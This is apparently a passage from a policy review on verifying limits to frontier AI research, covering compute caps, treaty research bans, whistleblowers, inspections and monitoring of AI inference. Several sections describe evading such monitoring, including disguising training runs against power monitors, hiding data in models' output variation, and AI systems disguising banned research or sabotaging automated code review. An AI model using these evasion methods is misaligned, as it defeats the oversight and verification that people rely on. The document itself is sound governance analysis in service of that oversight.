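Dean and Larsen argue that auditors could limit the error in the disclosures to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. This would require more than the basic four steps, which Dean and Larsen consider too weak to verify a slowdown. The figure comes from their analysis of possible loopholes, not from a trial audit.

If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent for capabilities might really be using 21 per cent, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would still be far below 66 per cent, so auditors could confirm a large slowdown. But they could not rule out a sizeable secret project. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is 60,000, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in under a day.

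Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is sceptical of this approach. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares three ways to slow AI down. Input limits reduce the resources that go into development, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before continuing, and speed limits restrict how much progress may happen in a given time. Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but judges them "fairly easy to game" and recommends combining all three in sequence.

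Dean and Larsen, who designed the scheme, partly agree. They are most concerned about compute outside the company's records and about capabilities work that the company has misclassified. Both can happen without deliberate deception, because staff under a cap have an incentive to settle doubtful cases in their employer's favour. Lifland argues that other approaches face much the same problem. A safety gate, for instance, needs someone to check that a company is not training an unapproved model on chips the auditors cannot see.

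Leicht still wants governments to prepare workable rules, because without them he expects politicians alarmed by fast progress to choose something blunter, such as shutting down a company or requiring all compute to be used for serving customers. Lifland and colleagues propose the latter, but only as a stopgap while better measures are set up.

### Separating safety from capabilities

A cap on capabilities work needs a rule for what counts. Training a model to spot errors in another model's reasoning could help developers both catch dangerous behaviour and train a better reasoner. Larsen and Dean's definition would count this as capabilities work. A strict reading of the rule would put a lot of safety research under the cap, but a generous one would let developers continue capabilities research by calling it safety research.

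Larsen and Dean acknowledge having no precise definition. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot use work outside the cap to make large capability gains. The auditor would then have to predict which projects will lead to such gains. Barnett's catalogue suggests that this would be hard, since the experiments behind the Transformer took so little compute that they would barely appear in a large company's disclosure.

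Under the August proposal, auditors would check that a company had published the results and most of the code from its safety projects, so that they would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety. A company that did capabilities research under the safety label would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues would first require companies to spend at least about 5 per cent of their compute on safety, a share small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25 per cent if the rules worked.

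Publication has drawbacks too. Companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less useful. Under the August plan, auditors would also make sure that companies publish any capabilities progress from the safety work. This removes one company's advantage over another, but it also gives the methods to every hidden project. Anyone designing an agreement that relies on a compute threshold would have to weigh this help to hidden projects against easier auditing.

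### How a fixed cap weakens

A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute allows more research as that compute grows. The training compute of notable models has risen about 4.1× a year. If a company's total compute grew at that rate, after about a year a 15 per cent cap would allow as much research compute as the company used before the cap, when research took 66 per cent of the total. This would still be less than the company would have used without a cap.

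An international agreement could stop this growth by capping the number of chips. But better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If compute efficiency grew 3× a year, a team with 4.4 times less compute could repeat its old experiments, on models of the same capability, after about 16 months. At 10× a year, it could do so after about eight months. The cap would slow software progress, so this would take longer, but officials would have to keep tightening the cap to hold down the pace of research.

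Lifland and colleagues point out another weakness of a constant percentage. It provides most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group wants the longest delay once systems are more capable and the risks are greater, so it would measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. The group's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) compares caps with rules that delay the use of new models in research, and favours combining the two.

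A percentage limit also doesn't distinguish dangerous experiments from harmless ones. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a more selective approach. Officials would identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to shift resources to research that makes automation safer or to deploying existing AI more widely. Progress could still be much faster than today. This approach would spare more useful research, but it would also let compute efficiency keep rising until a company crossed a threshold.

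### From companies to rival states

The United States could start by limiting the compute its own companies spend on research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it could do this and stay ahead of China because it has about nine times as much AI compute. If American companies spent 15 per cent of their compute on capabilities research and Chinese companies spent 66 per cent, the Americans would still be using twice as much. But several American companies would divide that compute among themselves, while China might pool its own. Parrack considers this objection.

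Lifland and colleagues are more cautious about how long the advantage would last. They put the American lead at four to eight months, and estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether. They argue that China's progress would also slow, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and fewer American methods to copy. They think a domestic slowdown could provide at most about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

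But the audit would be much harder between rival states. A domestic auditor can work inside a company, read its code and question its staff. Executives who sign a false disclosure risk penalties under their own country's laws, but if their government ordered the deception, its courts would be unlikely to punish them. The logs would also expose research code, datasets and customers' conversations to a rival.

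*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Verifying what that compute is used for is a further step. Kimpson's current sensor can tell training from inference, but training for a safety experiment and training for a capabilities experiment may put the same load on a chip. Inspectors could use the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose to examine code without revealing it to a rival, but they would still have to agree on what the research was for.

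Both governments would also have to accept the same auditors, and Lifland and colleagues expect them to demand more access than a domestic scheme would need. The group's plan for an international agreement would even make all AI research public. The group warns that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because neither could quickly prove what its chips were doing.

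## Monitoring researchers and their work

About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s to develop. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable, because no known method could reliably find every one in the world. Much of the research could therefore continue under an agreement that controlled only chips. MIRI, where Scher works, wants governments to forbid the most dangerous research too, which would require inspectors to monitor researchers' work as well as chips.

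If an agreement froze only compute, algorithms and data could still improve. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than machine learning might need very little compute. They point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no way to prevent superintelligence without it.

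### The draft agreement's research rules

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would move general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute it takes to get there
- methods for training across scattered sites or evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

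Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and open it to the division for review. Governments would have to stop banned research on their territory, and could not conduct it themselves or help anyone else do it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The ban would cover all these activities so that nobody could evade it by splitting a project across borders, for instance by having a company in one country pay someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

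Every member country would have a representative in the division, and researchers could ask the division for a ruling. Officials could move the boundary the same way as the compute thresholds, including by the thirty-day emergency procedure, and subject to the same American and Chinese vetoes. Each country would also need a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers working near the boundary, punish violations and take reports of accidental discoveries.

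The boundary is vague. An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covered any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models, and all AI research outside machine learning. The later wording restricts less research but leaves more room for dispute. A method that halves training compute might not count as a dramatic saving, yet ten such methods together could cut it a thousandfold. Scher's 2026 paper leaves open what to ban and covers only how governments could check compliance.

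### How many people could do this research

The fewer people who can advance the frontier, the easier it is to watch them. Scher and colleagues give a wide range of estimates.

| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People whom David Luan, head of an Amazon AI laboratory, would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge budget | Under 150 | One remark in an interview |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names in publications about six model families, rounded up to cover other companies |
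| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance figures |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions | Users of an AI website, students on an online course and counts of software developers |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure, but this is a judgement about where to draw the line, since nobody has surveyed how many people have the necessary skills. The component figures are also rough. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk given three months before the draft came out, put the technical staff of top companies at 1,000 to 2,000. The names on a publication identify people who helped build a large model, but these may not be the people who could find a better training method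 with eight chips.

A ban would also make many people stop voluntarily. Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. No data or model supports this figure, which Scher calls speculative and dependent on how credible enforcement is.

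If the guess is right, the ban would gain a lot of time. Suppose compute efficiency now grows 10× a year, so a 500-fold gain takes 2.7 years. With a tenth of the effort, the same gain would take 27 years if progress slowed in proportion to effort. It would take about 11 years if researchers now lose as much effort to duplicated work as Forethought assumes, because a smaller group would duplicate less.

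But the people who stop would mostly be those who respect the law, and a government that runs a secret project would not prosecute its own staff. If 20,000 people can do frontier research, 1 per cent of them is 200 people, about as many as the DeepSeek-V3 report lists as authors (199).

### Finding a hidden project

Scher catalogues 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Eight concern hidden projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five concern declared chips, and three are meant to stop capable models and methods from spreading. Some are not verification in the usual sense, such as having leaders announce that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. Scher ranks the mechanisms by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and relies on precedents from other fields rather than trials.

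#### Whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective sources on hidden projects. An employee, supplier or official could report a secret data centre or a banned experiment that outsiders could not see. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body would run confidential reporting channels, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Non-disclosure agreements could not stop anyone from reporting, and retaliation would violate the treaty. The United States has offered similar refuge before, through a 1949 law that let it admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families and a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

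Money could also encourage people to report violations. Scher and colleagues cite the whistleblower scheme that the US Securities and Exchange Commission runs under the Dodd-Frank financial reform act as a template. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government caught running a secret AI project might never pay a penalty, so other members of the agreement would probably have to fund the rewards. Scher and colleagues warn that some would see this as paying citizens to betray their countries.

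The whistleblower also has to get a message out. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could block or alter messages as well as punish the sender. Encrypted connections and the anonymity network Tor offer little protection to someone who works under video surveillance or on a computer with a hidden back door. Among other remedies, they suggest that every employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that a long conversation does not give anyone away. This could work at a declared site, but the visits would not include the staff of a secret one.

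#### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, recruit informants, and track a project's spending on staff and rented chips. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and prohibited interference with that monitoring. MIRI's draft copies both provisions. Its technical body would have no intelligence service and would rely on what members shared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has benefited from intelligence shared by its members, including on Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium.

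A secret AI project would be harder to find than a nuclear one. Data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave much physical trace, and Scher notes that research needs relatively few chips. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers.

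#### Interviews

Inspectors could ask researchers what they have worked on since the ban began, and look for contradictions between their answers. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related areas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety.

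The draft would let a researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But someone who worked on a secret state project would then have to confess in front of the government that ran it. Lie detectors would not help much. Scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all their personnel. Scher would treat a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further.

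#### International warrants

Researchers write down ideas, save code and record experiments, so a search of their offices and computers could produce direct evidence. Scher suggests international warrants, to keep governments from being lenient with their own researchers or abusing searches abroad. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so it is unclear whether a government with something to hide would comply.

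MIRI's draft has a weaker version. An inspection would require consensus on the governing council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. The inspected country would have 24 hours to grant access, could reject individual inspectors, and would face at most 20 inspections a year. During those 24 hours, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. This would make it hard to smuggle out chips but would not stop anyone from erasing files at the site.

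Scher also proposes sting operations. Undercover agents would pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join, or as customers to catch chip owners willing to rent to such a project.

### Watching declared organisations

After an agreement, a company such as OpenAI could keep selling its existing models but would have to stop developing better ones. Its staff would still have the skills and code for banned research. Scher would therefore require such organisations to declare themselves and accept monitoring.

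Resident auditors would monitor an AI company from inside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher and colleagues put the number at two per plant. The inspectors walk around the site, check daily logs and talk to staff. Auditors could do the same to find out whether a team that claims to be building products is improving training methods. However, a legal experiment and a banned one can look identical on a screen, and an employee can work out an idea at home. The auditors would also come from the United States and China, so each country would have to let the other's officials into its leading AI companies.

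Automated code review would cover more work and expose fewer secrets. An AI system would read all the code an organisation writes, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents. It would report only signs of banned research, such as a new training algorithm. Programmers already use AI tools to check code for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them.

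Inspectors would still need proof that the company had submitted all of its code. They would also have to trust the reviewing system not to miss violations, be misled by hidden instructions or sabotage the check. To make evasion harder, Scher suggests putting monitoring software on work devices and moving staff into secured offices where they cannot bring personal phones.

An agreement could also require researchers in controlled areas to register their plans before they start. University ethics boards already review studies on human subjects in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration does the same for clinical trials. Scher expects that automation could make reviews of AI research much faster. Registration would mainly prevent people from breaking the rules by accident. It would also deprive violators of an excuse, because anyone caught doing banned research would either have received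 approval by mistake or have avoided registration on purpose. Registration would not help detect unregistered projects.

Two other measures are easier to introduce but give weaker evidence. An organisation could keep records of its meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and show inspectors a selection on request. It could also have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly requires American chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher concedes that signed statements would not work against a highly competent violator.

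These methods suit companies that want to stay within the law, where monitoring would mostly catch mistakes and deter individual employees. A government that wanted to cheat could leave its declared companies alone and move a few of their best people to a secret site. The draft would have inspectors monitor researchers' employment, which might reveal such a move if the new jobs looked suspicious. In the 2025 talk, Scher called the whole plan for checking a research ban "a kitchen sink approach" and was not sure it would work.

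### What earlier research bans achieved

Governments have had some success restricting nuclear research. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a 2025 review of past bans, attributes this to three conditions. A stolen bomb design could save a rival many experiments, so secrecy was worth the effort. Officials could recognise sensitive facts, such as the critical mass of uranium-235. And nobody could build a bomb without mines, reactors and enrichment plants, which are hard to hide.

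These conditions hold less well for AI. Researchers carry their knowledge from one company to another, a result may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and anyone can rent chips from a cloud provider.

Cryptography is a closer comparison because it also consists of algorithms. The United States classified encryption as a munition in 1954 and required a licence to export it. Academics published a new and more useful kind of encryption in the 1970s anyway. By the 1990s, activists were printing algorithms on T-shirts, and a programmer had released a free encryption program online. The government dropped most of its restrictions on retail and open-source encryption software in 2000. But those controls applied to exports, and American companies wanted strong encryption, whereas a worldwide ban on AI research would also remove the legal market for the results.

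Treaties have a mixed record too. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly kept its weapons programme going for two decades, with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites. That treaty had no inspections, so the case doesn't test the mechanisms in Scher's catalogue. But it shows that a government can keep a great many scientists working on an illegal project, which is a bad sign for a plan that relies heavily on whistleblowers.

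Voluntary restraint has similar limits. In 1974, American biologists called for a pause in some genetic engineering until they had agreed on safety rules. The pause reduced such research, but Soviet scientists continued their experiments. Similar social pressure might produce much of the drop in effort that Scher expects from a ban, but have little effect on a state project.

### Costs to science and civil liberties

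Reviewers would have to decide which research is dangerous before anyone knows the results. Scher acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on translation, so a reviewer in 2017 could easily have approved it as work on a specific application. Stricter reviewers would stop more harmless research. The draft would also deliberately block some useful work, such as research on more efficient AI chips, which would save electricity but also make a secret data centre easier to hide.

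In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme that would let the government classify AI research and punish people who publish it. Courts would treat this as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and would presume it unconstitutional unless the government showed that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers training algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because they are instructions to a machine.

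The main US precedents do not settle whether courts would allow a ban on publishing AI algorithms. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, challenged the export rules that restricted publication of his encryption code, and won. *Restricting Dangerous Research* concludes that courts would probably strike down a ban on publishing AI algorithms. Mark and Scher are more cautious, because Bernstein's case ended before it reached the Supreme Court and the ruling depended on the code's academic use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by contrast, makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb tested that rule in 1979, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

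A government could also turn the monitoring against its critics. An earlier version of the rules, *Article IX* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have had inspectors track former researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. The current draft mentions only employment. In the 2025 talk, however, Scher suggested adapting the methods the United States uses to stop military and intelligence staff from defecting. The 2026 paper warns that bad actors could use some of its mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Scher considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive but thinks other mechanisms would need extremely careful safeguards.

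Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting the new powers with narrow legal authority, international control and transparency. Their comparison is fair if the choice is between their agreement and an unrestricted race, but it does little to reassure a researcher whose government already spies on its critics and would now have an internationally approved reason to do so.

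Paying researchers to do other work would be a gentler method. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work, so they had less reason to sell their skills. The draft's commentary cites it as a model for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of an agreement.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers are most useful when a project needs many skilled people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement begins. A hidden project now needs both experts and compute, but would then need only compute. In Anthropic's study, a team of AI agents outperformed two human researchers. If a secret project used such a team, inspectors would have no salaries to trace, no former colleagues to question and no families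 to offer asylum.

Whistleblower programmes could become much less effective if machines replaced most of a secret project's staff. Suppose each person in the project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report within a year is then 98 per cent with 200 staff, but 18 per cent with ten technicians looking after machines. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative, and the Soviet weapons programme suggests that fear can keep the true figure very low. The technicians might also not understand what the machines were doing.

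One reply is that governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could monitor people. Scher argues that this raises fewer legal and moral objections. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to grant speech rights to a language model, so inspectors could record everything an AI system wrote while doing research without violating any such right. But they also expect the First Amendment to protect text that a person uses a model to write. A scientist who directs AI assistants would therefore keep some protection, and the argument is strongest for systems that act without human direction.

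AI systems that do research may also leave better evidence than human researchers. A person can think through an idea in their head, but an AI system has to run on chips, where inspectors could check its inference for banned research. Automated code review works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code. Both methods are limited to declared organisations and monitored chips.

Governments could try to prevent such systems from existing or spreading. Scher suggests, for example, capping code at 5 per cent of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skills. But nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and Scher doubts that companies could protect their models against theft by a well-resourced state. Such measures may also come too late for existing models, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's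 new code.

Scher and colleagues want an agreement to take effect before AI can substantially automate its own development, partly for this reason. If the agreement comes later, people will still have to buy, install and power the chips, so informants and intelligence agencies will still have evidence to find. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for a research ban, because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design those experiments.

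## Monitoring AI inference

An automated AI researcher is a trained model running on chips, so it produces all its text and code through inference. Once such systems do most of the research, a project's research labour depends on its inference compute, which a count of training compute leaves out.

MIRI's draft agreement mostly leaves inference on existing models alone. Barnett considers this acceptable because those models are not catastrophically dangerous, a category that includes any model that could substantially help build a dangerous successor. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore treat restricting inference as a separate capacity, which governments need once someone has trained a dangerous model and rules on training come too late to prevent it. Since existing models already do some AI research, an agreement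 might need inference monitoring from its first day.

### How many AI researchers a cluster could run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every AI worker writes at the same speed:

number of AI workers = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per worker

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates how much data could leak out of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. At that rate, one GPU could run 40 AI workers if each wrote 50 tokens per second around the clock.

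| Chips | AI workers at 2,000 tokens per second per chip | AI workers at 200 tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 320 | 32 |
| 16 | 640 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 200,000 | 8 million | 800,000 |

The lower output may be more realistic for a large model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so generating 2,000 tokens a second would take 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed. Chips often generate text below that efficiency because fetching the parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. AI workers also need compute to read code and results.

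Under Forethought's assumption about duplicated effort, 640 workers provide about 48 times the labour of one, and 8 million provide about 14,000 times. The 200,000-chip data centre has 12,500 times as many chips as the 16-chip cluster, but only about 290 times as much useful labour. A small hidden project would therefore be less far behind than you would expect from its number of chips.

### Telling training from inference

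During training, chips run the model on some text and then work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as running the model, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. Training also produces distinctive patterns in power draw and memory use.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these patterns in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings do not reveal the model or its data. But the operator controls the hardware that produces them, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also points out, so the method would need chips with tamper-resistant readings.

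Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) clamped a current probe around one chip's power cables, as Kimpson later did. A large data centre would need many probes, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) designed a monitor for a single meter on the building's power supply. It looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which chips repeat a cycle about once a second, computing together and then exchanging results.

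| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with one reading a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 running 17 AI models and 25 other tasks | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
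| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 running a 168-million-parameter model | At least 99.9% of training periods detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power, with at least two readings a second | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of day-long runs |

Disguising training makes it less efficient, even when the disguise works. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The strongest disguise in the simulated data centre did not slow the chips, but small-scale training with it took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

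None of these studies tested a working data centre. Only Rahman and Tajdari recorded training spread across several chips, using machines with up to eight. They detected at least 99.6 per cent of this training, even when they disguised it in ways new to the classifier. This is encouraging because large training runs have to use many chips.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would classify a data centre full of AI systems doing research as running permitted inference. It would raise an alarm only when those systems trained a model to test an idea. These checks can therefore restrict experiments on monitored chips, but not the AI systems' other research work.

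### Recording what enters and leaves a facility

Cankaya and colleagues want to record all the data that crosses a facility's boundary. A gateway on the cables would produce a hash of each batch, a short commitment like those in Harack and colleagues' proposal. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later have the operator send the data behind any hash to a neutral facility for checking.

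Splitters in the optical cables would give each side its own copy of the signals, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. The gateway would also standardise the timing and format of messages, because either could otherwise carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has built one yet.

If the device worked, inspectors could conclude that the results of undeclared work had not left through the monitored cables. They would still need to block other routes out of the building, and they could not rule out undeclared work whose results stayed inside.

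The largest remaining leak is in the models' own output, which varies slightly for reasons that inspectors cannot fully check. An operator could use this variation to send hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the 200,000-chip data centre they consider, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

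Research results can be much smaller than a model. A page of 5,000 characters is about 40,000 bits and would take a thousandth of a second to send at that rate. Even a leak of one kilobit a day, the estimate for one of the smaller remaining channels, would carry the page out in 40 days. Recording traffic would therefore protect models from theft much better than it would stop new algorithms from being leaked.

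### Re-running declared work

Inspectors could close most of the main loophole in monitoring inference if they could rerun samples of the declared work and reproduce the model's output exactly. A mismatch could mean that the operator had used a different model or done extra work on the same chips.

Rerunning a model may not reproduce its output exactly, because chips round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *DiFR* (2025) uses statistics to test whether the differences between the original output and the rerun look like ordinary rounding or suggest another model, lower precision or different settings.

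Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. The tests used two common inference programs, without modification, on rented Nvidia GPUs, with inputs typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's exact parameters and number format
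- the way the operator divided the work between chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, which is the number of requests that the chips process together

Different cards of the same type also gave identical results. The exceptions were some models in compressed number formats, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

Inspectors would not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For one of the two main kinds of layer, the program's results exactly matched those of four types of Nvidia GPU. For the other, more complex kind, all 71 million values matched in a test with 4,000 tokens.

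A small sample is enough to detect widespread cheating. If an operator falsifies a share p of its records and inspectors check k of them at random:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Checking 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of detecting an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check that many records each day. If a hidden project used 16 of a data centre's 200,000 chips and the operator falsified the matching 0.008 per cent of records, the same daily sample would have a 23 per cent chance of including a falsified record on any given day, and a 92 per cent chance over ten days.

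This calculation assumes that the hidden work appears in the records under a false description. Sampling cannot directly find work that the operator left out of the records, but rounding can also help reveal it. An undeclared request changes the batch size, which often changes the last digits of the declared results. Some newer software gives the same result at any batch size, so an agreement might have to require software whose results vary with batch size.

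Cankaya tested only inference on Nvidia chips. Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which the rounding program does not yet cover, although repeated runs of several such models on GPUs matched. A successful rerun proves that the declared model produced the declared output, but the output could still be banned research.

### Checking content for AI research

Detecting banned research by AI workers requires examining the content of their work. Scher proposes automated classifiers that would screen every prompt, output and use of software tools. Many AI companies already run classifiers to detect prohibited uses. Scher thinks adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the classifiers covered all of a company's inference would be much harder. Traffic records and reruns could supply part of that proof.

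To protect users' privacy, inspectors would ideally see only the cases that the classifier flagged. But there could be far too many for people to review. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 330 million requests at an average of 6,000 tokens each. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand requests would produce about 330,000 false alarms a day.

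A classifier would also struggle because the boundary of banned research is vague. A business that trains a small model to sort invoices may use much the same code as someone working on frontier models. Scher also warns that users, or the AI systems themselves, might disguise banned work as permitted work.

### Allowing only approved models

Inspectors could avoid reading everyone's work if monitored chips ran only models that could not do banned research. Scher considers lists of approved models, lists of forbidden models and limits on model size. Scher favours a list of approved models because it is hard to rule out that a model has research skills.

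To get a model approved, a developer might filter research material out of its training data, train it to refuse research tasks, or test it to show that it lacks research skills. All three methods are currently unreliable. Inspectors would also need proof of which model each chip was running, which is difficult to get when companies keep their hardware and software secret, though reruns could help. The closest precedent is digital rights management, the technology used to prevent copying of films and music, which has a poor record.

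A strict list could be expensive, because a model that writes good commercial software can probably help with AI research too. Officials would have to either ban some of the most useful models or approve them and check their outputs. An agreement would probably need both a list and content checks.

### Keeping research-capable models from spreading

Automating banned research in secret takes unmonitored chips and a capable model. If Scher's limits on training data and test scores failed to prevent such models, governments could try to stop them from spreading. Companies would have to protect their models from theft, and governments would restrict the publication of models. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Scher calls this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a type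 of software.

Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting who can use a model or which models companies publish, but they think securing models against theft still needs significant work. Models that run only on particular hardware would be less useful to a thief, but no working prototype exists. None of these measures would stop a government from secretly using a model its own companies developed.

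#### A delay before a new model helps build the next

Governments could also let companies develop research-capable models but delay their use in research. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this in November 2026 in a set of principles for AI legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for its own models.

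A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year in which each new model helped build its successor. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26. The rule would matter most if automation made each round very short. It would not limit how much a model could improve in one round, and the previous model could continue the research during the wait.

Inspectors would need reruns to identify which model had done the work and content checks to identify what research it had done. The rule would also slow only the companies that followed it, while a hidden project could put each new model to work immediately.

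### Few chips and many copies

Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on only a few. The best openly published models take up about one terabyte. A server with eight H200 chips has 1.1 terabytes of memory, so it could hold such a model and still fall well below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft. With little memory to spare, it would probably run far fewer than 320 AI workers.

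Inspectors would therefore need to monitor nearly every cluster that could run a capable model. If they monitored 99 per cent of a million chips, the remaining 10,000 could run 400,000 AI workers at the higher output, or 40,000 at the lower. Scher concludes that content checks would give high confidence only if they covered nearly all the relevant clusters.

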